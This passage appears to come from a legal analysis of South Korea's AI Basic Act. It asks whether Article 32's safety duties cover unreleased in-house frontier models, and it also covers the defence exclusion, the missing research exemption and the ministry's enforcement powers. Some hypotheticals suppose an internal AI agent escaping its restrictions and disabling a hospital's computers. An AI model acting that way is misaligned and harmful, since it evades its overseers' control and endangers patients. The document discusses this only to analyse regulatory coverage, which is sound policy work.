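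Article 32 requires an operator to identify, assess and mitigate risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", which adds to the problem with Reading B. BSA reads the phrase as including development and training. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its staff use it from April and sells it from November. Under Reading B, it has no safety duties during the seven months of internal use. In November it can report on the risks it ran in May, but it can no longer reduce them or monitor incidents that have already happened.

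A duty can make sense even if it covers stages before the company acquired it. The draft Notice's rule on substantial modification suggests that the ministry accepts that a company can acquire the duties late and still have to deal with earlier stages. Reading A also looks back to some extent, since the company in the example above crosses the threshold on day 40 and must then consider the first 39 days. Some risks from training, such as those caused by poisoned data, remain in the finished model, where a company can still find and fix them. Reading B is therefore compatible with the life-cycle phrase, but it gives the phrase much less effect, because a later assessment cannot address the risks of internal use.

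### Reading C: systems meant for release

Reading C is probably the most attractive as policy. It would require a company to examine a future product while the company can still change the design, and it would not apply to pure research. It also fits how engineers normally use "lifecycle", to mean the period from a product's design to its withdrawal.

Reading C has the least support in the text. The drafters knew how to refer to a planned release, since Article 31(1) applies to an operator that "intends to provide" a product, but they did not use this wording in Article 32. Reading A has to add to Article 32 that the operator developed the system, and Reading B has to add that the operator provides it. Reading C has to add that the operator intends to provide it, and then treat the lack of that intention as an exemption.

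A company's intentions can also change, and it may not have any at first. A developer might train a large model, see how good it is and decide a year later whether to sell it. If a company planned a launch and cancelled it in June, it is unclear under Reading C whether the duties would end in June even if staff kept using the model every day. The ministry could look at contracts, budgets and marketing plans, but a company that wanted to avoid the duties could record that it had made no decision.

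A drawback of Reading C is that it excludes teacher models because nobody ever planned to release them. A teacher model is usually more capable than the student that its developer sells, and may be the only one of the two above the threshold.

Another problem is that Reading C would ideally cover a start-up training its first product, but such a company is not an operator until it provides AI, unless a court reads "provides" in Article 2(7) to include preparing to provide. Applying Reading C to the start-up therefore requires a generous interpretation of two articles.

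### The purpose and history of Article 32

The Act's general purpose can support almost any answer, because Article 1 aims both to protect people's rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. According to Park, the ministry said in January 2026 that the Act follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", which would favour starting the duties late and applying them to as few systems as possible.

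Article 32 has a more specific purpose. According to Park, the ministry turned the high-impact rules into protection for customers but changed little about the frontier safety rules under Article 32, because they affect only a small group of developers. He writes that the Safety Assurance Guideline kept its original aim of protecting public welfare from the risks of frontier systems. If Article 32 is meant to protect the public rather than customers, a model without customers isn't an obvious exception. An internal agent that disables a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not its developer also sells access to it.

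The international texts that Park names as sources mostly support starting the duties before release. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments affirmed that safety matters across the AI life cycle and that those who develop unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for it. They did not limit that responsibility to systems on the market. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 is a general statement about safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Both are political documents, and neither was meant to determine when a Korean company's legal duties begin.

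California's SB 1047 is more informative because it was a bill with detailed duties. Before training began, developers of covered models would have had to adopt a safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down. They would also have had to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, so the bill would clearly have covered in-house use. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, about two months before the Korean committee merged its own bills.

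Park says only that SB 1047 partly inspired Article 32. Supporters of Reading A can argue from this that the Assembly borrowed an approach that did not depend on release. Their opponents can reply that the Assembly had a model for regulating training and internal use but copied none of the wording that covered them. I find the reply slightly weaker, because Article 32 is only a few lines long and leaves almost all its detail to the ministry.

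European law supports the opposite conclusion. Park matches Article 32 with the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. In the EU, a provider is someone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Since the Assembly modelled the Korean Act on the European one, it may have assumed that safety duties apply to suppliers and not considered anyone else. That assumption would favour Reading B or C.

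The ministry had wanted the Act to declare a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. Civic groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle in 2023, and the next Assembly removed it. Companies could have cited the principle to argue that every duty should start as late as possible. Its removal takes away that argument but does not show that the Assembly wanted duties to begin before release.

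### How a Korean court might decide

Korean courts generally give a strict reading to rules that burden private parties. They can consider a rule's purpose, but they are reluctant to extend the rule beyond the ordinary meaning of its words to the disadvantage of the party it burdens. The Supreme Court's Facebook decision of 21 December 2023 fits this practice. Showing that Facebook's rerouting had bad effects was not enough for the court to treat it as a "deterioration of telecommunications user interest".

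A company resisting the duties for an in-house model would use this to argue that Article 32 is ambiguous because it does not specify how the operator must be connected to the system. The company would then ask the court to adopt the narrowest option, Reading B.

The ministry could answer that the Facebook case was about extending a word beyond its ordinary meaning, which Reading A does not do. The company is an operator in the ordinary sense of the definition, and its model is an AI system above the threshold. Requiring a release would add to Article 32 a condition that the Assembly included only in Articles 33, 34 and 35. Strict construction does not normally require a court to create an exemption that is not in the statute.

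Reading A seems the best of the three, though not by a wide margin. It fits the contrast between the articles, gives the life-cycle phrase its full meaning and matches the draft Notice. Reading B is a serious alternative, and a court worried about penalising a company under an unclear rule might well choose it. Reading C looks more like a good amendment than an interpretation of the existing text.

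### Two identical models

In a hypothetical case, a company in Seoul and a laboratory in Daejeon train identical models, each with 3 × 10^26 operations. Both models meet the conditions on technology and risk. Each organisation uses its model to run internal research agents, and nobody outside has access. The company also sells a chatbot based on a much smaller model of its own, while the laboratory sells nothing and has never provided AI to anyone.

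| Reading | Company with a chatbot | Laboratory with no products |
|---|---|---|
| A | Owes the safety duties for the large model | Owes nothing |
| B | Owes nothing unless it releases the large model | Owes nothing unless it releases the large model |
| C | Owes nothing unless it plans to release the large model | Owes nothing; a planned release matters only if preparing to provide AI counts as providing it |

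Under Reading A, the company has to assess the model's risks, monitor its agents and send the results to the ministry. If one of its agents escaped and shut down a hospital's computers, the company would have to report it within 24 hours under the draft Notice. The laboratory would have no duty under the Act to tell the ministry if its agent did the same thing, even though the chatbot played no part in either accident.

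The company could argue that this is unequal treatment. Equality is a constitutional right, and the two organisations differ in no way that affects safety. But a court could not extend the duties to the laboratory, because the laboratory does not meet the definition of an operator. It could only exempt the company, which would make the treatment equal but leave the public unprotected from both. A court might reasonably prefer to let the Assembly deal with part of the problem first.

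Under Reading A, a small change in what a developer provides to others can start or end its safety duties for a large model that it has not changed. If the laboratory gives a hospital a small, harmless speech-recognition model for free, and this makes it an AI business operator, it immediately owes safety duties for its large research model. The laboratory would then have a reason not to share useful minor models. Conversely, if the company stopped selling its chatbot and provided no other AI, it would presumably stop being an operator, and its duties for the large model would end even though the agents kept running.

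In its action plan, the national AI strategy council (국가인공지능전략위원회) asks the ministry to set up a national superintelligence research institute by the end of 2026. The institute would develop advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks). If it did not provide its models to others, it would be in the same position as the laboratory.

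The action plan also calls for the government to obtain at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Many projects will share the chips, so no single run is likely to use them all. Still, a Korean public laboratory could plausibly cross the threshold within a few years.

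### Foreign companies with unreleased models

For now, the question matters most to the few American developers whose released models may already exceed the threshold, because they may well have larger models that they have not released.

An American company that sells a chatbot in Korea and keeps a more powerful model in-house in California is an operator, so Reading A appears to cover the in-house model. But Article 4(1) applies the Act to conduct abroad only if that conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Running a research model in California might not have that effect, even though selling the chatbot clearly does, and the company could argue that Article 4(1) requires the ministry to look at each activity separately.

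Whether the model has enough connection with Korea may depend on how the company uses it. If the in-house model writes training data for the next version of the chatbot, it affects Korean users indirectly, which may be enough. If the company uses the model only to look for new drugs in its own laboratory, the connection is much weaker. The risk that an escaped agent could damage Korean computers creates an even weaker connection, at least until such damage occurs. A Korean company could not object that its model lacks a connection with Korea, so Reading A would cover some Korean models while leaving out equally dangerous American ones.

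Article 32's safety duties apply to some foreign operators, since the Future of Privacy Forum lists submitting the results of safety measures among the tasks of a foreign operator's domestic representative. This does not show which of those operators' models the duties cover.

### What the review of the Act could change

#### Item 34 of the action plan

In Item 34 of its action plan, the council criticises the Act's regulatory articles as insufficiently clear, fair, practicable and consistent with international rules. It considered postponing the Act, but because of practical constraints, including the need to consult the Assembly, it recommended fixing the problems after the Act took effect. It asked the ministry to form a group to prepare amendments by mid-2026, and attached one list of changes for the Decree and Guidelines and another for the Act.

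Neither list covers when the safety duties begin, but several of the proposals would affect the choice between the readings. One would change the protected person from the user to the affected person. This would not alter the text of Article 32, which mentions neither. It would slightly strengthen Reading A, though, because Reading B relies partly on the idea that the Act exists to protect customers, and the amendment would weaken that idea.

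Another proposal would divide duties more clearly among those who develop, distribute and operate AI. Its effect depends on how it defines a developer. If the definition covers only those who both develop and supply AI, the amendment could confirm Reading B. If it covers anyone who develops AI, the amendment would go further than any of the three readings, because it would also apply to a laboratory that sells nothing.

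The council also wants to clarify how far a developer is responsible for what happens further down the supply chain. This proposal assumes that somebody has received the AI, so it fits Reading B best, but it would not exclude the other readings.

In the long term, the council wants each ministry to update the laws for its own field, after which the science ministry would remove overlapping duties from the Basic Act's rules. This works well for AI in hospitals or trains, but a general-purpose model that does research inside its developer's offices does not belong to any ministry's field. If sectoral laws gradually replaced the Basic Act, Article 32 would have to remain for any AI-specific law to cover such a model.

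#### The working group and the industry's proposals

The ministry launched its AI Basic Act Improvement Working Group in March 2026, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society. BSA, a participant, expects the group to consider whether the duties in Article 32 should apply to models or systems, who should bear them, and whether a compute threshold is still appropriate.

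BSA's preferred rule, under which the safety duties apply to models, would fit Reading A, or Reading C if the Assembly limited it to planned products, because a model can exist before anyone has chosen a use for it. In its December 2025 comments, BSA took the opposite position on the high-impact duties. It wanted these to apply to systems because the risk comes from specific uses. The two positions are compatible, since one set of rules would cover powerful technology and the other would cover sensitive applications. BSA does not say that the safety duties should cover unreleased models, and its members might not want that.

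BSA argues that a business should bear duties only for risks it knows about and can control. This principle does not exempt the developer of an unreleased model, so it favours Reading A, whether or not BSA intended that.

In October 2025, CCIA asked for separate duties for developers, who build and provide systems, and deployers, who build those systems into services. Its description of a developer keeps the word "provide", so a rule written in those terms would favour Reading B.

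Changing the threshold could also matter. If the group replaced it with a test of what a model can do, an in-house model could still qualify, and the choice between the readings would be unchanged. If the test were instead based on the number of users or on revenue, an unreleased model would have neither, so the result would be the same as under Reading B without any change to the definition of an operator.

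Park recommends separating the rules for AI systems from the rules for products and services that use AI. This is the clearest support for Reading A among the published proposals, although his aim is to protect affected citizens, not to address unreleased models. He also wants lawmakers to distinguish the risks of developing, distributing, deploying and consuming AI. A law that did this could impose duties at the development stage, before distribution.

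Other critics are less concerned with when the duties begin. *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Seeking Balance Between Industry Innovation and Social Risk* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, recommends enforcing the Act in phases and raising its penalties. Phased enforcement would set the date by which companies must comply, not the stage at which a model becomes subject to the duties, so the recommendation doesn't support any of the readings. Lee also reports a warning from Korea's human rights commission that the Decree's lack of clarity would probably leave gaps and loopholes. The unclear status of unreleased models seems a good example.

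#### Bills to amend the Act

Neither the amendments that took effect in 2026 nor the training-data amendment that the cabinet cleared in October changes the safety duties.

Two of the bills that 안 described in August come closer. Kim Hyun's bill would require operators to limit an AI agent's authority in advance. The words "in advance" would remove the oddest result of Reading B, which is that an operator could act first and assess the risks later. It would still be unclear who counts as an operator.

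If designation under Kim Sung-won's bill on dangerous models depended only on how dangerous a model is, it would cover both the chatbot company and the laboratory, which none of the three readings does. Its effect would depend largely on whether the final text placed the resulting duties on operators or on whoever controls the model.

A short amendment to Article 32(1) could settle the question. Adding "that it has developed, whether or not it provides the system to others" would enact Reading A. Adding "that it provides" would enact Reading B, and "that it provides or intends to provide" would come close to Reading C. Covering the laboratory would also require a change to Article 2(7) or a separate rule for anyone who trains a model above the threshold. California's current law is a precedent for part of this, since it expressly requires large frontier developers to address catastrophic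 risks from using their models internally. The Assembly could not have drawn on that law in 2024, because it was enacted after the Korean Act passed, but the working group can use it now.

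## The defence exclusion and the missing research exemption

Article 4, which sets the Act's scope, extends it to some conduct abroad and excludes some defence and security AI. It does not exempt scientific research. A company with an unreleased research model might worry that the Act covers it, since lawmakers wrote an exemption for defence but not for research. It could also conclude that research needed no exemption because the Act already did not cover it.

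### What Article 4(2) excludes

In Kang's translation for NYCU, Article 4(2) excludes from the Act any AI "developed or used solely for national defense or security purposes" and leaves the details to a presidential decree. The Future of Privacy Forum paraphrases this as "developed and deployed exclusively" for those purposes. The difference probably comes from a dot, which can mean "and" or "or", between the two Korean verbs. The Decree's phrase about constructing and operating AI has a similar dot.

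"And" makes more sense here. Under "or", a model that a company developed solely for the army would stay outside the Act even after the company began selling it to banks, which the Assembly can hardly have wanted.

The exclusion covers only AI systems whose sole purpose is defence or security and that are of a kind the Decree specifies. Kim Yong-min, a Democratic Party member of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, objected to the second condition when the committee considered the bill on 17 December 2024. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, he said that leaving the definition to a decree meant "broadly excluding everything". He asked whether the state could use the exclusion to track lawmakers' locations, as he said it had done during the "recent insurrection", meaning the president's brief imposition of martial law two weeks earlier. He also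 suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that defence could have its own law if necessary.

Kim's concern was reasonable but somewhat overstated, because a decree cannot go beyond the Act it implements. The word "solely" should stop the government from excluding a system that also has civilian uses. Civil-society groups were not reassured, and a report from APC (2025), a network of such groups, lists the exemption among the Act's controversial parts.

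The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release of 12 November, explains that Article 2 of the draft set out the defence and security tasks that qualify for the exclusion. The draft therefore seems to have defined the exclusion by what the AI is for, not by naming particular systems. The press release does not mention anyone responsible for deciding whether a system qualifies. For high-impact AI, by contrast, the draft gave the ministry 30 days to answer an operator who asks about its system, extendable once by 30 days.

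Without a similar procedure for defence AI, the developer has to judge for itself whether its model qualifies. MSIT could disagree if it investigated, and a court would have the final say. A letter from the defence ministry would be useful evidence, but nothing in the press release suggests it would settle the matter.

The final provision may differ from the draft. Digital Policy Alert records that the President signed the Decree without some elements of the earlier drafts. The ministry also moved the transparency rules from Article 22 in the November draft to Article 23 in the version Shin & Kim describe.

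### Three models with military uses

#### A model built solely for the military

The exclusion works best for an ordinary defence contractor. Without Article 4(2), a company that trains a model to plan air defences, delivers it to the military and uses it for nothing else would be a development operator, because it has developed AI and provided it to someone. With the exclusion, the company has no duties under the Act for that model, even if Article 32 gives an operator safety duties for every qualifying system it has developed.

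If a military research institute trains the same model for its own use, the defence exclusion makes little difference to the operators' duties, because the institute has not provided it to anyone.

A harder question is whether selling excluded AI can make a company an operator for other purposes. The air-defence contractor might also keep a large civilian model for its own research and sell nothing else. If the military sale counted as providing AI, the contractor would be an operator, and its research model might then come under Article 32. A court should ignore the military sale when it decides whether the contractor is an operator. Although Article 4(2) excludes only certain AI, not businesses, Article 2(7) classifies a business by the AI it provides, and the Act does not apply to the air-defence model.

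#### A dual-use model

The Act applies to a model that finds vehicles in satellite images for the army and also estimates harvests for insurers, because the model is not solely for defence. The company cannot claim the exclusion just for the army's use of it.

The company could, however, make a separate copy for the army and retrain it on classified images. The more the company changes the copy, the stronger its claim to have developed a new AI solely for defence. That claim would be weak if the company only gave the copy a new name and adjusted a few settings, because it did nearly all the development for other purposes.

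Whether the exclusion covers the army's copy of a model could decide whether the Act applies to the unreleased original. If the copy is excluded and is the only AI that has ever left the company, the company is probably not an operator, and the original stays outside the Act. If the copy is not excluded, the company has provided AI, and the same arguments apply to its models as to any other operator's.

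#### A research model lent to the defence ministry

Suppose a company trains a model for civilian research, keeps it in-house for a year and then lends a copy to the defence ministry. If Article 4(2) means "developed and used", the model does not qualify for the exclusion, because the company developed it for civilian research. It probably doesn't qualify under "developed or used" either, as long as the company's own scientists keep using it for civilian work. The choice between "and" and "or" matters only if the company hands the model over completely and stops using it.

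Lending an existing model to the defence ministry could bring a company under the Act for the first time, because the ministry is a separate body and, unless it only tests the model, the company has provided AI to it. If the company instead built a new model solely for the same military job, it would stay outside the Act. It is odd to treat the company differently for offering a model it already has, but the difference follows from the word "solely" in the defence exclusion.

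On 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, 33 members of the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a bill to regulate defence AI separately, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). They wrote that the Act's defence exclusion left no separate legal basis for systematically regulating the development, operation and safety of defence AI.

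### No exemption for research or testing

The current Act does not seem to contain a matching exemption for civilian research or for testing a model before release. The Ministry of Science and ICT's list of article headings includes none on either subject. An article with a broader heading could still contain an exemption, most plausibly Article 4, "Scope of application", but Kang and the Future of Privacy Forum mention only its rules on conduct abroad and defence. They wrote before the January 2026 amendment. Shin & Kim's summary of the Act in force, written after the amendment, lists exceptions to the transparency duties and none for research.

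The Assembly had an obvious opportunity to add a research exemption when it amended the Act. The amendment inserted Article 22-2, on establishing and supporting AI research institutes, and Article 22-3, on research institutions for securing AI technology. Both are in Chapter III, which covers industry promotion, whereas the operators' duties are in Chapter IV. The minister's permission to set up an institute under Article 22-2 does not exempt the institute from Article 32.

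The revised Decree of July 2026 also does not appear to exempt research, judging by the summary in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Article 24, on demonstration infrastructure, comes closest to a provision on testing. It is another promotional article, and its heading does not suggest that companies using the facilities are exempt from their duties.

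The lack of a research exemption matters most to researchers who share their work. A university group that publishes a model's weights for other scientists to study could argue that it does not run a business related to the AI industry, but its scientific purpose alone would not exempt it.

### Did the Assembly mean to include research?

Lawyers often argue that a law which lists one exception rules out others. On this view, the Assembly exempted defence and not research, so it meant research to be covered. The argument gains some strength from the EU's AI Act, on which the Assembly modelled the Korean one. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide to the European law, describes three exclusions that all appear in Article 2:

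- AI for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3));
- AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6));
- research, testing and development before AI reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)).

The Korean ministry compared its defence exclusion with the European one. Two research exclusions appear a few lines later in the European text, so the drafters presumably knew about them, but they did not include them in the Korean Act.

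But defence exclusions are so common that Korea's is poor evidence that legislators decided carefully about everything else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, found similar exclusions across its sample. Governments tend to keep military matters under separate and often unpublished rules, a reason for exclusion that has nothing to do with civilian research. Asia Business Daily's account of the committee meeting is consistent with this, since it describes members arguing about defence, copyright and the ministry's powers of investigation but reports no discussion of research.

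Europe needed a research exemption that Korea may not have needed, because under European law a company can become the provider of an AI system by "putting it into service". *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Chio, Song and colleagues at Korea's AI Safety Institute, translates the definition of this term, which includes supplying a system for one's own use. A European laboratory that builds a system and uses it only in-house can therefore be a provider. Without a research exemption, some of its experiments could carry a provider's duties.

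The Korean definition of an operator does not cover putting AI into service for one's own use, so a laboratory that keeps its model to itself already falls outside the definition. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI agents, also reads Article 2(7) as covering "the developer that provides" AI. An exemption for research that never leaves the laboratory would therefore have had almost no effect.

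At least one group of researchers has reached a similar conclusion about its own work. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) assesses a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic data. It concludes, without relying on a research exemption, that merely developing the tool is unlikely to bring it under the Act unless someone builds it into a medical device or uses it in a clinic. One would expect researchers to read a law about providing AI this way, but their view has no legal authority, and a diabetes tool raises none of the issues of a model above the compute threshold.

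This explanation seems better than the idea that the Assembly deliberately included all research, but it works less well for a company that is already an operator. If such a company runs a large research model in-house, a research exemption could have taken that model out of Article 32. Because the Assembly didn't write one, the company has to argue that Article 32 never covered the model, for instance because the safety duties begin only at release.

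The lack of a testing exemption has a similar effect. In Europe, a developer can rely on Article 2(8) when it tests a system it has not yet released. A Korean operator testing a new model above the threshold has no such provision, and it is subject to a safety article that covers the whole life cycle. The two laws may treat tests on the public similarly. The European exclusion does not cover real-world testing, and a Korean company that carries passengers in an experimental self-driving bus is probably already providing them with an AI service.

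### AI that is "developed and used"

Article 4(2) offers another argument for reading the Act more broadly. It excludes AI that is developed and used for defence, and does not mention providing it. If the Act applied only to AI that someone provides, the argument goes, the Assembly would not have needed to exclude AI that is merely used. On this argument, the Act must cover some AI that its developer never provides to others.

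Kim Yong-min seems to have assumed something like this. His example was the state using AI to track lawmakers, which does not involve supplying AI to anyone, and he apparently thought the Act might have restrained such tracking if not for the exclusion. The 33 lawmakers behind the defence bill also connected the exclusion with a lack of rules on developing and operating defence AI. But neither Kim's question nor the bill's summary deals with the definition of an operator, and the minister did not tell Kim that the Act would have covered the tracking.

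The best reply is that the exclusion still matters even if every operator's duty depends on providing something, because armed forces usually get AI from contractors, and a contractor that supplies a targeting system provides AI in the ordinary sense. "Developed and used" is also a natural way to describe a system's purpose. A system is military because of why someone built it and what soldiers do with it. The sale has little to do with that, because the contractor sells to get paid.

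The word "used" in Article 4(2) has an effect even if users do not count as operators. Under Article 35(2), state agencies that intend to use high-impact AI should give priority to products that have undergone an impact assessment. Article 4(2) exempts the defence ministry from this when it buys a weapons system.

Parts of the Act apply more widely than the operators' duties. In Kang's translation, its definition of AI ethics covers standards for everyone in society "in all areas of AI development, provision, and use". The drafters evidently saw these as three different activities and listed all three when they wanted to cover them, but they defined a development operator as someone who develops and provides AI. This is rather good evidence against the wider reading. The breadth of the ethics definition also explains why a defence exclusion might mention use, since without the exclusion the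 ethical standards would extend to the army's own systems.

The argument from Article 4(2) therefore gives little support to the claim that the Act imposes duties on companies that only use AI internally. It is slightly more useful against an operator that denies any duty for its in-house model, because it shows that the drafters could think about AI in terms of development and use. But Article 4(2) is about which AI to exclude, and Article 32 has to be interpreted mainly from its own words.

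### Laws that mention internal use

The EU's AI Act deals with in-house models more directly. Under Recital 97, as adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A recital guides interpretation and is not itself a rule, but a European company would be unwise to ignore its limits.

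An in-house agent that rejects job applicants would fail the European exemption's condition about rights, and one that keeps a paid service running might fail its condition about products. The Korean definition of an operator contains neither condition, so a company that has never provided AI does not become an operator merely because its internal agent affects an applicant. The ministry could not use the European conditions to change that, because they limit an exemption that the Korean Act does not have.

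California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, whether or not anyone else ever receives it. The largest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks.

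The law separately defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A similar clause in Korea would resolve most of the questions about closed trials and outside testers. Under the Korean Act, the meaning of "provide" determines both whether a developer is regulated at all and whether a particular kind of access counts as providing the model.

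The Korean ministry knew about the Californian law when it drafted the Decree, since its November 2025 press release cites the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The ministry could adopt that threshold but not the law's definition of who is covered, because a decree cannot add operators that the Act leaves out. A Californian and a Korean developer can therefore have quite different duties for the same unreleased model, even if it exceeds the threshold in both places.

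The comparison with California is less helpful for determining what an existing Korean operator must do. California's law mentions internal use when specifying what developers must include in a detailed safety plan. Article 32 contains no such detail on any subject, so the fact that it doesn't mention internal use doesn't show that it excludes it. Its reference to the whole AI life cycle could cover internal use just as well, though less clearly.

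## What the ministry can do about an unreleased model, and what companies have promised

Even if Article 32 covers an operator's unreleased model, the ministry has to find out about the model before it can enforce anything. An unreleased model has no customers who might complain and no public version for officials to try. The Act's main enforcement provisions are Article 40, on investigations, and Article 43, on fines.

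### How an investigation works

The minister may investigate after learning of an actual or suspected breach, or after receiving a report or complaint about one, according to Shin & Kim. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the breach must concern the duty to label AI output, to make high-impact AI safe and reliable, or to carry out the Article 32 safety measures and submit the results. Suspicion that an operator has ignored Article 32 is therefore enough to open an investigation.

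The ministry can then require the operator to hand over data and can send officials to its premises to examine business records and other documents. For an unreleased model, the most useful records would probably be the training logs, which show how much computation the company used, and the activity logs of any agents.

If the investigation confirms a breach, the ministry can order the operator to stop and correct it. It is less clear whether the ministry could make a company switch off an unreleased model. The Act bans no type of AI, and a company breaches Article 32 by failing to manage a model's risks, not by using the model. The ministry would most naturally order the company to carry out its safety duties. It could also argue that running the model without the required safety measures is itself the breach, so the company must pause the model until they are in place. A pause seems reasonable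 for an agent that has already caused damage, but a court might find it excessive if the company had only sent its documents late.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes ministry powers over operators but none over their suppliers. A cloud company may know a good deal about a customer's training run, but the ministry apparently can't compel the company to share that information unless it suspects the company itself of a breach.

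Some companies seem to fear the investigation more than the fine. In 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* described Article 40 as one of the Act's most controversial provisions and warned that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. The government was considering exceptions in the Enforcement Decree, but the newspaper criticised them for lacking clear criteria.

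### A company that denies being an operator

People in Korea disagree about whether the Act covers in-house AI. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, asked for 19 changes to the law. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as services for outside customers, according to 부산일보's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). Two months earlier, the lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* had written that a company does not become a use operator merely because its staff use generative AI to summarise internal documents.

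The lawyer's view fits Article 2(7) much better. The federation may have been thinking of companies that are already operators, or may have wanted an explicit exemption rather than rely on an interpretation. But if large companies are unsure whether the Act covers their internal AI systems, the ministry may well try to apply it to them.

The company in Seoul that sells a chatbot is clearly an operator, so it can argue only that Article 32 does not cover its in-house model. That argument is a weak reason to refuse an investigation, because the ministry can open one on suspicion alone.

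The laboratory in Daejeon, which has never provided AI to anyone, has a stronger case. Article 40 gives the ministry powers over AI business operators. Under Korea's general law on administrative investigations, an agency can investigate only if a statute provides for it or the other party cooperates voluntarily. If the laboratory is not an operator, the ministry has no right to its records.

The ministry could reply that it cannot know whether an organisation is an operator until it has investigated. If a bare denial were enough to prevent an investigation, a company that secretly sold its model could keep officials out by claiming to have no customers. A court would probably look for a compromise. It might let the ministry investigate if there were some evidence that the organisation had provided AI, such as a contract or a customer's statement. Evidence that it had trained an enormous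 model should not be enough.

이 advises companies to keep an inventory of their AI systems that records, among other things, whether they provide each one to outsiders. A laboratory with such an inventory could support its denial without opening all its files.

### Which breaches lead to a fine

For most duties, the ministry can fine a company only if it ignores a corrective order. Shin & Kim and Future of Privacy Forum both describe two breaches that the ministry can fine directly. The maximum is 30 million won in each case. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, omits these exceptions and reports that the ministry can fine a company only for ignoring an order.

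| Breach | Route to a fine |
|---|---|
| No advance notice to users (Article 31(1)) | Direct |
| No label on AI output (Article 31(2) and (3)) | Only after the operator ignores an order |
| Safety duties for high-performance AI (Article 32) | Only after the operator ignores an order |
| Duties for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Only after the operator ignores an order |
| No domestic representative (Article 36) | Direct |

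Shin & Kim do not name a sanction for Article 32. Article 32's place in the table is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's account that the ministry can investigate breaches of the safety duties, issue orders and fine those who disobey.

An operator that neither assesses its unreleased model nor tells the ministry about it therefore risks no immediate fine. The ministry could fine it only after discovering the breach, investigating it and issuing an order that the operator then ignored. An operator that complied with the order would pay no fine, even if it had run the model for two years without any safeguards.

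It is also unclear whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley lists refusal among the breaches that can lead to a fine, but the Future of Privacy Forum does not. If the Forum's list is complete, a company could turn officials away without being fined, and the ministry might then lack the evidence it needs to issue an order.

The maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a model above the threshold. The run of 10,000 chips for 290 days described earlier uses about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, it costs about 140 million dollars, roughly 7,000 times the maximum fine. A developer of that size is more likely to comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the government, which may also be supplying some of its chips, than to avoid the fine.

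A court challenge to a fine could settle some of the Act's open questions. Under Korea's general law on administrative fines, a company that objects within 60 days can have a court decide the matter. If the chatbot company ignored an order about its in-house model and then contested the fine, the court would have to decide whether Article 32 covers models that an operator keeps for itself.

### The grace period

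The Ministry of Science and ICT is hardly using these powers yet. In November 2025 it announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. By the time the Act took effect, the grace period also covered investigations and corrective orders, according to Shin & Kim. The ministry will make exceptions only for serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights.

An internal agent that shut down a hospital's computers and endangered patients might well be an exception. An agent that escaped its restrictions but harmed nobody almost certainly would not be, and neither would an operator's failure to submit its documents.

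The grace period is a ministry policy and does not delay the duties, which have applied since 22 January 2026. An operator with a qualifying model does not get another year to prepare once the period ends. If it still has no risk management system when enforcement begins, the ministry can order it to set one up immediately.

The period will end in January 2027 at the earliest. Jie reported that officials might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, but as of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced an extension.

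There are some reasons to expect an extension. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI in fields such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, as 이 notes. The Korean ministry is also revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to publish them in January 2027 but may not do so until the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). It would be awkward to start fining companies while the guidance is changing. These reasons are much weaker for Article 32 because the revision is not about that article, so the ministry could extend the period for high-impact AI alone.

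### How the ministry could learn of an unreleased model

The Act almost certainly doesn't require operators to register a training run or notify the ministry before training. Neither Future of Privacy Forum nor Shin & Kim mentions such a requirement in its summary of operators' duties, and it would be hard to overlook in advice written for companies.

Other governments have required earlier notice. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the EU's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required American developers to report planned and ongoing training of very large models. Korea adopted a compute threshold but does not require similar notice.

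Korea instead leaves it to the operator to decide whether its model meets the Decree's three conditions, and an operator that concludes its model does not meet them has nothing to submit. Operators can confirm with the ministry whether their AI is high-impact, but Shin & Kim and Future of Privacy Forum mention no similar procedure for the three conditions.

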